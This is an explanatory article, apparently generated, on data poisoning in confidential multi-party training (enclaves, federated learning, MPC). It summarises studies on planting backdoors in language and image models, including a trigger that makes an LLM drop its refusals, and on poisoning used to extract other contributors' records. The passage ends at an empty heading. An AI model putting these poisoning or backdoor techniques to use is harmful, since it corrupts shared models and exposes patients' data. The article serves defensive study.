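# Data poisoning and data quality in confidential multi-party training

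## Pooled training on data that nobody else can see

Confidential multi-party training means training one machine-learning model on data from several organisations, none of which may see the others' records. It mainly interests organisations in health care and finance, where a single organisation often has too little data to train a good model, and privacy law or competition stops it from sharing its records. Engineers have built such systems with isolated hardware, with protocols that let each organisation keep its own data, and with cryptography. Because all of these methods keep the records secret, they also prevent the participants from checking one another's data. A contributor (a party that supplies training data, or updates computed from its data) can therefore put in poisoned, mislabelled or worthless records without the others being able to notice.

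Suppose ten hospitals each hold 10,000 scans, each labelled "tumour" or "healthy". They want to train one detector on all 100,000 scans, and each hospital expects a copy at the end. One of the ten may be hostile, hacked or careless, but the other nine do not know whether there is such a hospital, or which one it is.

A single bad hospital here controls a tenth of the training data, which is a large share. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021), a survey of decentralised training methods, says that only a tiny fraction of devices may be malicious when training runs across hundreds of millions of phones, but that the rate can be much higher across a few organisations. When Nijsse, Su and colleagues tested defences for a group of water plants in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), they gave the attacker three of the ten participants.

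### Training inside an enclave

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. The machine's operator should be unable to read or alter the code and data inside it, even with full administrator rights. Intel's SGX isolates a single process, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX isolate a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's H100 chips extend the protection to the GPU, which matters because early enclaves had no GPU and little protected memory (128 megabytes in 2018).

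Isolation alone would not reassure a hospital, since it cannot see what runs on a distant machine. Remote attestation lets it check. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes how the enclave produces a report containing a hash of the running code (a short value that changes if the code changes) and a signature from a key that the hardware's manufacturer endorses. If the hospital knows the hash of the code it agreed to, it can compare that hash with the one in the report.

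Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018), in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, set out a procedure that later systems largely follow. For the ten hospitals it would run like this:

1. The hospitals agree on the training code, the model's architecture and its settings. Each of them can inspect all of this and compute the hash.
2. Each hospital encrypts its 10,000 scans with its own key and uploads them. The storage does not need to be trustworthy.
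3. A cloud server starts the enclave and loads the agreed code. Each hospital asks for the attestation report and checks both the signature and the hash.
4. If they match, the hospital opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave and sends its decryption key through it.
5. The code in the enclave uses the keys to check where each batch came from and whether it arrived intact. It discards batches that fail, decrypts the others, shuffles the scans of all ten hospitals together and trains.
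6. The hospitals receive the finished model.

*Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate enclave to manage the keys. It attests the training enclaves on the owners' behalf, hands over the keys and then deletes them, so nobody can run another training session on the same data without asking the owners again.

At the end the cloud operator has seen only encrypted files, each hospital has seen its own scans and the model, and no human being has seen the pool. (The model can still give away something about the scans behind it, which is a separate problem.)

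### Federated learning and multi-party computation

In federated learning the scans never leave the hospitals. A central server sends out the current model, each hospital trains it for a while on its own scans and returns an update, meaning the change that its training made to the model's parameters. The server averages the ten updates, applies the result and starts another round. If $\theta_t$ is the model in round $t$ and $\Delta_i$ is the update from hospital $i$, then with hospitals of equal size

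$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\Delta_i .$$

The server sees every update, and every hospital sees every intermediate model. Chen and colleagues point to attacks in which a malicious server uses the updates to reconstruct training data or to work out whether a particular record was in the training set.

Secure aggregation is the usual answer to that. The hospitals add random masks to their updates, and the masks cancel in the sum, so the server can recover only the total. But this also prevents the server from checking individual updates for anything odd. Nijsse and colleagues observe that the masking inadvertently hides poisoned updates, and *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* adds that the server cannot trace a suspicious update to the participant that sent it.

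Secure multi-party computation (MPC) puts all the data into one computation and protects it with cryptography instead of trusted hardware. Each hospital splits every number in its data into random-looking shares and sends one share to each of a few servers. With two servers and arithmetic modulo 1,000, for instance, the number 7 could become 412 and 595, which add up to 1,007, or 7 modulo 1,000. Either share alone reveals nothing. The servers train on the shares by exchanging messages and finish with shares of a model. No server sees a scan unless too many of them collude. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) uses protocols for two, three and four servers, and assumes that one server is corrupt. MPC adds so much overhead that Chen and colleagues consider it practical only for small datasets and models.

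| Approach | What leaves the hospital | Who can read it | What a bad hospital controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central enclave | Encrypted scans | The attested code | Its scans and labels |
| Federated learning | An update in each round | The server | Its scans and labels, and its updates |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | A masked update in each round | Nobody; the server learns the sum | Its scans and labels, and its updates |
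| MPC | Shares of the scans | No single server | Its scans and labels |

### Bad data and the people behind it

Data poisoning means supplying training records chosen to make the resulting model misbehave or leak information. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts poisoning by its aim. An availability attack makes the model worse at everything. A targeted attack changes its answer on a small number of chosen inputs. A backdoor attack adds hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, the hospitals' detector might work well on ordinary scans but label any scan with a certain small mark as healthy.

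Availability attacks tend to be noticeable because they lower accuracy for everyone. Backdoors and targeted attacks are usually hard to notice, and Chaudhari and colleagues found that monitoring standard accuracy figures was not enough to detect the ones they tested. Clean-label poisoning is even harder to detect because its records have correct labels and look normal, so even a radiologist who could open every file might find nothing wrong.

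Low-quality data are mislabelled, duplicated, stale or irrelevant records that someone supplies without intending an attack. They are common. Gu and colleagues manually checked the 1,000 images listed for one actor in a well-known public face dataset. Only 49.7% showed the actor, 24.3% were plainly mislabelled, and the links to the remaining 26.0% no longer worked. Anyone could have inspected that dataset and reported its errors, so there is little reason to expect better of data that only their owner can see.

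The same authors allow for three sorts of bad contributor, and it is worth keeping them apart because they call for different remedies:

- A malicious hospital picks its records to do harm. It probably knows what defences the others have agreed on, and can work around them.
- A compromised hospital is honest, but an attacker has got into its systems and sends data through its legitimate channel. Vetting the hospital beforehand would not help much, though the hospital may well cooperate with an investigation afterwards.
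- A negligent hospital has poor data and no plan. It isn't hiding anything, so a fairly crude check might catch it, and money or embarrassment might make it improve.

These categories overlap in practice. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) mentions a participant that promises to train on a full dataset but uses only part of it to save money. This is deliberate, but it isn't an attack on the model. All of these hospitals look the same from outside, since each uploads an encrypted file that passes the authenticity check.

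A malicious consortium member already has some of the control over training that outside attackers find hard to get. NIST regards poisoning as difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some of this control, so its assessment is less reassuring for the other nine members. The documented cases NIST lists are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three kept learning from whatever the public sent them, and none was a closed consortium.

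### What attestation leaves open

If the tenth hospital switches the labels on 500 of its scans, the attestation report is still genuine and the hash still matches. The authenticity check also passes, because it establishes only that the batch came from the holder of the hospital's key and did not change on the way. The enclave then trains as agreed on 500 false labels and produces a faulty model, even though every safeguard has worked.

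The central gap in confidential training is that attestation shows which code ran but not whether the input was true. Nijsse and colleagues write that an enclave "attests a computation rather than the validity of its input data". Gu and colleagues concede the same limit in their authenticity check, which keeps out data from unregistered sources but not bad data from registered participants.

Guo and colleagues note in their ExclaveFL paper that attestation reports made when an enclave starts typically contain no hash of the datasets, because the data may not have arrived yet. Adding a hash would help to establish which scans were used, but not whether a scan labelled "healthy" came from a healthy patient. Their system records such hashes but does not aim to detect poisoning that happened before training began.

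MPC has the same gap because of how cryptographers define security. They call a protocol secure if its participants can learn and do no more than they could in an ideal world where a trusted party collects the datasets $D_1, \dots, D_{10}$, computes the training function $f(D_1, \dots, D_{10})$ and returns the result. That trusted party accepts whatever it receives, so a poisoned $D_{10}$ is a legitimate input, and a protocol that faithfully trains on it satisfies the definition. Chaudhari and colleagues had to add a second requirement, that the resulting model also withstand poisoning by a limited number of data owners. An enclave is in effect a hardware substitute for the trusted party, so it has the same problem.

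Normally, a data team would open a sample of the scans, have a radiologist reread the labels and ask the hospital about anything strange. Confidentiality rules this out, and Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) point out in *UTrace* that the standard automated methods for cleaning training data cannot be applied directly either. Chen and colleagues assume that enclaves can efficiently check whether a dataset is trustworthy and useful without exposing it, and they build the rest of their system on that assumption. Code in an enclave can analyze the decrypted scans, but the assumption does not address the much harder question of whether any computation can reliably tell a poisoned scan from a clean one.

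Gu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that "data confidentiality is in conflict with model accountability". By accountability they meant tracing a wrong prediction to the training records that caused it and to whoever supplied them. They were writing about federated learning and related methods, in which repeated averaging removes the link between a record and the model. But they acknowledged that encrypted uploads to an enclave create the same tension, since only the owner can view the contents. The conflict is less severe if a program inside the enclave can track who supplied what, as in their own training system, CalTrain, than if a person has to read the records.

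### Choosing data versus tampering with updates

Central enclave training gives a bad contributor less control than federated learning does. In federated learning, the tenth hospital runs the training on its own computers, so nothing forces $\Delta_{10}$ to come from training on scans. The hospital can skip the training, exaggerate its update, or send made-up numbers. Plain averaging does not limit the size of $\Delta_{10}$, so one hospital can move the model arbitrarily far. The hospital also sees $\theta_t$ in every round and can adjust its next update in response.

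NIST calls this model poisoning, as distinct from data poisoning. A hospital could directly send any update that it could produce by training on bad scans, so an attacker who controls the updates can do everything that an attacker who controls the data can, and more. Data poisoning is easier, though, and can even result from a clerk's carelessness. According to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, it requires only some influence over how a participant collects its data, without any interference in the training software.

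The attested code in the central enclave computes every update, so any limit it sets on how much one scan can change the model also applies to the tenth hospital. That hospital chooses its 10,000 scans and their labels, but Gu and colleagues stress that it cannot interfere with the training after submitting them. It must therefore choose its attack before the first round, without seeing an intermediate model. In *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*, Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues argue that fixing the data in advance significantly limits an attacker, whose attack must then work regardless of what data the others contribute.

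Some of that advantage disappears if the hospitals retrain regularly. A hostile hospital then gets a finished model after each session and can use it to prepare its next batch of data. The attackers in the three public cases on NIST's list did much the same with models that their owners kept updating.

Federated learning can get similar protection by putting an enclave in each hospital. In *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025), the enclave signs the hospital's update together with measurements of how the training code ran and a fresh challenge from the server, which prevents the hospital from reusing an old report. The server accepts the update only if the code and its settings were the agreed ones. The tenth hospital can then influence the model only through its choice of data, unless it can break the attestation of a machine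 in its own building.

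## How much damage one contributor's data can do

Once attestation has fixed the training code, the tenth hospital can only choose its scans and their labels. How much damage it can cause with them depends mostly on what it wants the model to do. Researchers have planted backdoors in large language models with as few as 250 documents, yet in another experiment a hostile participant with a tenth of the data achieved almost nothing.

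### How a few records change a model

Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce its average error over the whole pool. If poisoned records make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the pool, that average is

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta).$$

Suppose the tenth hospital poisons 250 of its scans, which make up 2.5% of its own data and 0.25% of the pool. The clean scans then have about 400 times the total weight of the poisoned ones in the training loss. If the 250 labels are random, they push the parameters in different directions, and thousands of similar scans with correct labels counteract them.

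Now suppose all 250 scans carry the same small mark and the label "healthy". No honest scan contains the mark, so the clean term doesn't penalise the model for learning that the mark means "healthy", and the poisoned term rewards it. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering poisoned data, states that, in general, a small poison set must direct enough of its combined influence toward one behaviour to change the model despite the much larger clean corpus.

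### Three aims

An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to counteract the honest data across all inputs, so the damage depends on the poisoned share of the training data, $\varepsilon$. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that if the error varies smoothly near the clean optimum, the added error generally grows with $\varepsilon^2$. Cutting the share from 10% to 0.25% would then cut the added error by a factor of 1,600. In the paper's language models, the added error instead grew as $C\varepsilon^a$, where $a$ was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

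A backdoor avoids this conflict and leaves ordinary test accuracy mostly intact, because clean test data do not contain the trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared attacks on two standard sets of small images, at poisoning rates up to 20%. Backdoors worked on 97% to 100% of triggered images, while accuracy on clean images never fell by more than 3.3 percentage points. Flipping labels lowered accuracy visibly.

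The remaining aim is an error on one subgroup or one chosen input. Test accuracy is an average weighted by how common each kind of case is, so if a rare tumour makes up 1% of the test scans and the model starts missing half of them, accuracy drops by only half a point. An error on a single patient's scan does not show up at all unless that scan happens to be in the test set, as *SAGE* (2026) notes. Testing each subgroup separately would help, but only for subgroups that somebody thought of. (Some poisoning aims instead to make the model leak other contributors' records, which the next section covers.)

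A contributor's power to cause errors on a subgroup depends on how much of that subgroup's data it holds. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, trained a sketch classifier across ten participants and had the hostile ones relabel all their circles as donuts. When three hostile participants happened to hold 64% of the circles, the model misread 12.6% of circles, compared with 0.6% without an attack. In another run, five hostile participants held half of all the data but only 21% of the circles, and the attack had no effect. A specialist hospital with most of the pool's scans of a rare tumour could therefore largely determine how the model handles that tumour, even if it supplies little other data.

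*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives a similar worst-case theorem for a learner that picks whichever rule makes the fewest errors on its training data. If the consortium wants an error rate of at most 2%, an adversary who can corrupt slightly more than 1% of the records may be able to prevent the learner from guaranteeing that rate, by flipping just over half the labels in a region that holds about 2% of the data. However, the adversary in the proof can pick records from anywhere in the pool, which a single hospital cannot do.

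### About 250 documents at every size

Researchers used to describe the attacker's strength as a percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the absolute number of poisoned documents matters instead. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. The poison was meant to create a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

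The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of 50 counted as noticeable, and the rise exceeded 200 in every model poisoned with 250 or 500 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack may work at every size because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean data.

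In a later experiment, resumed training taught an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. In a related run, the poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks.

Their fine-tuning results are closer to what a consortium would probably do, which is to take a finished model and train it further on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to drop its refusals of harmful requests when a trigger appeared, and the amount of clean data, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, made little difference. For $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of size $n$, they fitted the success rate as

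$$\text{success} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

On this curve, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. Other formulas could fit similarly well, according to the paper. With GPT-3.5-turbo and the language-switching backdoor, passing 80% took 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes tested.

The figure of 250 does not hold for every training setup. Lowering the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) raised the number of poisoned examples needed for GPT-3.5-turbo from 20 to 90. Further clean training weakened the backdoors, and 100 corrective examples were enough to cut the GPT-3.5 backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The backdoors also triggered only simple behaviours: producing gibberish, switching language and complying with requests the model would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues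 left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data, and they did not test medical images.

### Later evidence on count and share

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found that a backdoor in a fine-tuned language model began to work at roughly 50 poisoned examples, largely regardless of whether the dataset had 1,000 or 10,000 examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a backdoor needed 23 examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, also concluded from 161 fine-tuning runs that the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor works, but their more complicated backdoor never worked with fewer than 750. The number needed therefore seems fairly stable for a given behaviour but varies a lot between behaviours.

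Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest limit on this damage in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of models that later became software agents, then gave the models ordinary clean post-training. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, one version of the backdoor fired on 20% of test prompts. With 2,500 documents, it fired on 1.4% in a single run. The backdoor was weak, though not harmless, even with ten times as many documents as sufficed for gibberish.

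Image studies usually report the poisoned share of the training data. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found that backdoors failed completely at a 0.1% share. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that did poorly at 1% succeeded consistently at about 5%. *RPP* (2026) reports over 95% success at 0.3%, in datasets where some classes are far rarer than others, as tumours often are. These findings don't contradict the count result, because if dataset size is fixed, the count and the share rise together and the experiment can't show which of them matters.

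For the ten hospitals the distinction matters most when the consortium grows. Suppose it expands to 100 hospitals and a million scans:

- If the count decides, 250 poisoned scans work as well as before, even though they are now 0.025% of the pool. The extra members also make it likelier that somebody is hostile. If each hospital independently has a 1% chance of being hostile or hacked, the chance of at least one bad member rises from about 10% to 63%.
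- If the share decides, growth protects everyone. An attack that needs 1% of the pool takes 1,000 scans among ten hospitals, but 10,000 among 100, which is everything that one hospital contributes. Beyond that size no single member could carry it out.

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, assume that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data. They describe a radiology model compromised by 250 images in a million, which an insider slips in during routine work. The case is hypothetical and built on earlier studies, and they did not test whether the number holds for hospital images.

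### Harm without an attacker

Most bad records in a pool like this are probably accidents. Two studies cited in *CanID*, a paper on classifying childhood cancers, used sex-specific genes to check sample labels. They found samples labelled with the wrong sex in 40% to 46% of gene-expression datasets, although these were only a small proportion of the samples in each dataset. Staff enter much of the information accompanying X-rays by hand, and *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* reports frequent errors and gaps in it.

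Some data defects come from the way institutions divide up their work. *Development and Application of Deep Learning Models for Case Finding* reviewed 100 cases in which a model and a hospital's cancer registry disagreed. In 45 of them, the hospital had only benign follow-up reports and not the patient's original diagnosis. In 5, the registry had missed a real cancer.

Mismatched record-keeping between hospitals can do similar damage. In *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology images*, Marini, Marchesin and colleagues (2025) used 10,604 tissue slides from a hospital in Catania and one in Nijmegen. Each Catania report described one slide, while each Nijmegen report described a block of tissue that could cover several. Software that assigned labels from the reports marked 47 of the Catania training slides as coeliac disease, 23% fewer than the 61 labelled manually.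 For Nijmegen it marked 217, 3% fewer than the 223 labelled manually.

Marini and colleagues corrupted labels at random and found that performance held up until about 10% were wrong. If every label from the tenth hospital were wrong, the pool would just reach that limit. But these errors would all fall on one hospital's patients and scanners, so they might do more harm than errors spread evenly. Duplicates can also increase a hospital's weight. If the tenth hospital accidentally uploads its archive twice, it supplies 20,000 of 110,000 scans, and its share rises from 10% to 18%.

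A single defect can also matter more than its size suggests. *Reliability of a convolutional neural network in segmenting multiple sclerosis lesions* reports that the team noticed only afterwards that one patient's annotation was blank, and that removing it substantially improved their results. The team could open the file, but in a confidential pool nobody outside the contributing hospital could do so.

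### Why carelessness and attack look alike

Honest labelling errors tend not to be random. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, explains that doctors confuse some diagnoses much more often than others, so wrong labels in cancer datasets commonly replace one particular diagnosis with another. Targeted poisoning leaves the same pattern. If the tenth hospital labels 250 early tumours "healthy", the cause may be an overcautious pathologist, an old diagnostic guideline or a saboteur, and the records could be identical in all three cases.

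A hospital can create a backdoor by accident. Suppose it uses one portable scanner mainly for routine check-ups, and the scanner prints a small symbol in the corner of each image. Most of those patients are healthy, so the model may learn that the symbol means "healthy".

Hospitals also differ in their patients and equipment, and *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* observes that these differences make malicious behaviour harder to detect. A subtle attacker can stay within the normal variation between hospitals. The 250 poisoned scans are 2.5% of the hospital's data, so a rule strict enough to reject a hospital with that error rate would probably reject some honest hospitals too.

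### Do realistic contributors control enough data?

Sceptics argue that many published attacks let the attacker control too much of the training data. *Test-Time Attention Purification* poisoned half of the training data in its main experiments, following earlier work. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) says that most backdoor research poisons 5% or less, but even 5% is a large share for one participant among thousands. A review of federated learning, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), cites evidence that averaging the participants' updates can dilute wrong-label poisoning until it is largely ineffective.

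The experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis is unusually close to the ten-hospital case, and it partly supports the sceptics. One hostile participant out of ten, with 9.8% of the data, added a trigger to 242 records, or 2% of the pool. The backdoor worked on 0.73% of test images, barely above the 0.42% without an attack. With three hostile participants, it worked on 21.9%. However, training changed only the last layer of the network, about 1.3% of its parameters, which makes a backdoor harder to learn. The success rate was also still rising when the experiment ended.

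The table converts several results into the amount of data the tenth hospital would have to poison. It keeps the same number of poisoned examples where a study found that the number determines the effect, and the same share where a study reported a share.

| Experiment | Poison used | Outcome | Equivalent for the tenth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 fine-tuning | 50–90 examples | Over 80% success | 50–90 scans (under 1% of its data) |
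| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | 250 documents | Success at every model size | 250 scans (2.5%) |
| *RPP*, very uneven classes | 0.3% of the data | Over 95% success | 300 scans (3%) |
| *BackdoorVLM* | About 5% of the data | Consistently high success | 5,000 scans (50%) |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis, three hostile participants | 6.8% of the data | 21.9% success | 6,800 scans (68%) |

One hospital could carry out the attack in every row, although the last two would require it to corrupt at least half of the data it sends. In a consortium of 100 equal hospitals, no single member could carry out the last two. The sceptical case is therefore strong for large federations and for attacks on overall accuracy, but much weaker for ten hospitals facing a backdoor, or for a rare disease for which one of them supplies most of the data. The attacker also need not be the hospital's management.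 Abtahi and colleagues consider routine insider access the most feasible route, and list radiology technicians and research coordinators among the people who have it.

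## Poisoning the pool to extract other contributors' data

A contributor can also poison the pool to learn what the others put into it. The tenth hospital might want to know whether a certain politician had a scan at one of the other nine, or how common a disease is among their patients. It plants poisoned records in its upload, waits for the enclave to finish training, and then queries the finished model. The planted records make the model leak more about the other hospitals' data than it otherwise would, even though nobody breaks into the enclave or departs from the protocol.

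Models leak information about their training data even without poisoning. Membership inference means using a model's behaviour to decide whether a given record was in its training data. This can reveal a person's diagnosis if, say, everyone in the pool had the same disease. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, tested ordinary fine-tuned language models. Their method identified 14.0% of the training records, compared with 1.8% for earlier methods, while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other records.

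### How planted records expose someone else's

To infer membership, an attacker has to distinguish a model trained with the target record from one trained without it. This is usually hard because one ordinary scan among 100,000 makes almost no difference to the model. Planting extra copies of the scan would make it harder, because the model would learn the scan from the copies even if the genuine record were absent. The attacker instead needs poison that makes the model's behaviour depend more on whether the genuine record is present.

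The simplest example is a classifier that labels each scan by a majority vote of the most similar scans in the pool. Suppose the planted records give the wrong label a majority of one in the vote on the target patient's scan. The classifier then returns the wrong label unless the genuine scan is also in the pool, in which case its vote changes the result to the correct label. A single query therefore reveals whether the patient's scan is in the pool. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) prove in *Truth Serum* that this attack works perfectly against such classifiers.

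Mislabelled copies of a record lower a neural network's confidence in the record's true label, so the genuine record becomes an exception with a large influence on the network. In one of the *Truth Serum* experiments, the target was a picture of a ship. Without poisoning, the models were at least 99.98% confident that it was a ship, whether or not they had trained on it. After poisoning, their confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if they had trained on it, and never above 2.4% if they hadn't. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the model had trained on the picture.

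### What the Truth Serum attacks achieved

These experiments are fairly old and used small models, but later work still builds on them. The percentages in the table are the share of cases the attacker identified correctly while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest.

| What the attacker wants to know | Planted records | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a chosen image was in the training data | 8 per target | 7% | 59% |
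| Whether any of the other party's images were | Half of the pool | 9% | 16% |
| A person's recorded gender | 16 per target | 1% | 30% |
| A six-digit secret in a text | 64 per target | 9,018 guesses (median) | 230 guesses (median) |

Eight images were about 0.03% of the training data. Poisoning had the most effect on the records that had been safest. For the 5% of images that were hardest to identify, four planted copies raised the success rate from 0.1% to 43%. The easiest 5% were already so exposed that poisoning made little difference. Having an ordinary scan therefore does not protect a patient whom an attacker targets.

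The attacker needs to know roughly what the target looks like. When Tramèr and colleagues gave the attacker only a similar image, the attack's success rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6. A hospital that once treated the same patient might well have a similar scan.

The second row of the table covers an attacker with no particular target. Two parties pooled 12,500 images each, and the hostile one gave all of its images the same label. This made membership easier to infer across the other party's data. To find half of that party's images, the attacker had to accept a false-alarm rate of 24% without poisoning, but only 3% with it. The motivating example was a few hospitals training together under secure multi-party computation. In the ten-hospital pool, the same attack would require five hospitals to collude.

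The gender result came from census records. Without poisoning, the attack did worse than guessing gender from the person's other details, so the model revealed nothing extra until someone poisoned it. In the result for six-digit secrets, the attacker also chose the text just before the secret. When the attacker could only plant records, the reduction in guesswork was much smaller, roughly a factor of 3.5.

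Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of security for multi-party computation fails here too, because a participant can make the agreed computation reveal more just by choosing what data to contribute.

### Learning statistics about the other contributors

A hospital may want to learn about its competitors' business more than about any one patient. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) studies an attacker who wants to know how common some property is in everyone else's data. In one example, several small companies train a spam filter together, and one of them poisons the pool to learn how negative the others' emails are, which might show that their business is going badly.

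The attacker plants records that all have the property and carry the same label. If the property is rare in the honest data, these records dominate and change the model's answers on borderline cases. If it is common, the honest records outweigh them. The attacker can tell from the model's answers whether the property is rare or common, without needing confidence scores.

In the experiments, the attacker had to distinguish between two possible rates, such as 5% or 10% negative emails, or 40% or 60% women in census data. With about 10% of the training data poisoned, the attacker was right more than 90% of the time. The attack worked even for a random property unrelated to the model's task, where an earlier attack without poisoning barely beat random guessing. Most of the models were simple, with 1,000 or 2,000 training records. But there is also a proof that the attack can succeed whenever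 the training method generalises well, so a better model would not necessarily leak less.

Ten percent of the pool is all the data one of the ten hospitals supplies. Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues (2022), in *SNAP*, needed far less. By poisoning 0.4% of a census dataset, they could tell with 96% accuracy whether 1% or 3.5% of the records had a particular property. In the hospitals' pool, 0.4% would be 400 scans. They needed to plant at most eight records to tell, with over 95% accuracy, whether the property occurred in the data at all. However, their main attack used the model's confidence scores.

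Such an attack on the hospitals' model would reveal an average across the other nine hospitals, which is less useful than a figure for one named competitor. But in a consortium of two, there is only one other member, so the average would be that competitor's own figure.

### Amplifying leakage with correctly labelled records

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, targeted whole classes of images, such as all the aeroplanes in a training set. They tried poisoning with mislabelled images and, in a clean-label version, with correctly labelled images altered too slightly for a person to notice. The alterations made the network's feature extractor (the pre-trained part that summarises an image) represent these images like images of the target class.

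Leakage here is the chance that a random training image scores higher on the membership test than a random outside image, so 0.5 means the test is no better than guessing. In one network trained on 10,000 honest and 1,000 planted images, leakage rose from 0.60 to 0.93 when the planted images had wrong labels and to 0.86 when they had correct ones. The attack with correct labels lowered the network's accuracy by only one percentage point.

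However, the clean-label attack was weaker than these averages suggest. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it identified 1.7% of that network's training images, compared with 1.1% without poisoning, so it could rarely identify an individual record with much confidence. It also required the attacker to know the feature extractor and the victim to leave it unchanged. Fine-tuning the whole network nearly eliminated the clean-label effect, with scores of 0.58 without poisoning and 0.59 with it, but mislabelled images still raised the score to 0.94.

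### Language models and fine-tuning

Recent work shows that language models can leak whole records in this way. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,040 maths or coding exchanges, plus a few planted by an attacker. The planted exchanges taught the model to produce a question when asked for one on some topic. The attacker hoped that the model would then also reproduce questions that other people had contributed.

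With 50 planted exchanges, the share of questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8% in the most affected case. But in another combination of model and dataset, the share fell from 1.2% to 0.8%. On a third dataset, with shorter and more general questions, two of the four models leaked less on most measures after poisoning.

The number of planted records mattered more than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. With 100 planted exchanges, the recovery rate for one model stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% as the training set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 exchanges. Asking the model ten times as many questions raised the rate to 19.3%. Training only on the answers reduced word-for-word leakage, from 6.5% to 1.7% in that model.

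*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on secrets with a known format, such as a patient's nine-digit identity number. The attacker knows the text around the number but not the number, and plants records that drive the model away from wrong numbers in that position. The correct number then stands out when the model trains on the genuine record.

In a federated learning experiment, one hostile participant out of ten tried this on 100 secrets held by the others. The share of secrets that the model would produce more than half the time rose from 0–7% to 83–100%, depending on the model. When the attacker could only supply data, the share was 54–100%. This version used 100 planted records per secret, and the model made 20 passes over the data, which probably helped memorisation. The attacker also needed a stand-in model with the same architecture as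 the victim's. This requirement wouldn't prevent the attack in an attested system, because every contributor has inspected the architecture.

The consortium could also start from a pre-trained model that somebody has tampered with. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes attackers who alter a model before publishing it so that, after someone else fine-tunes it, it leaks whether a particular record was in the fine-tuning data. Attestation can confirm which pre-trained model the enclave loaded, but not that the model is harmless.

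Poisoning can also make membership tests give false answers. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) used poisoning to make existing tests on language models perform well below random guessing. A hospital using such a test to check whether the consortium had used its withdrawn records could reach the wrong conclusion.

### Why accuracy checks miss the attack

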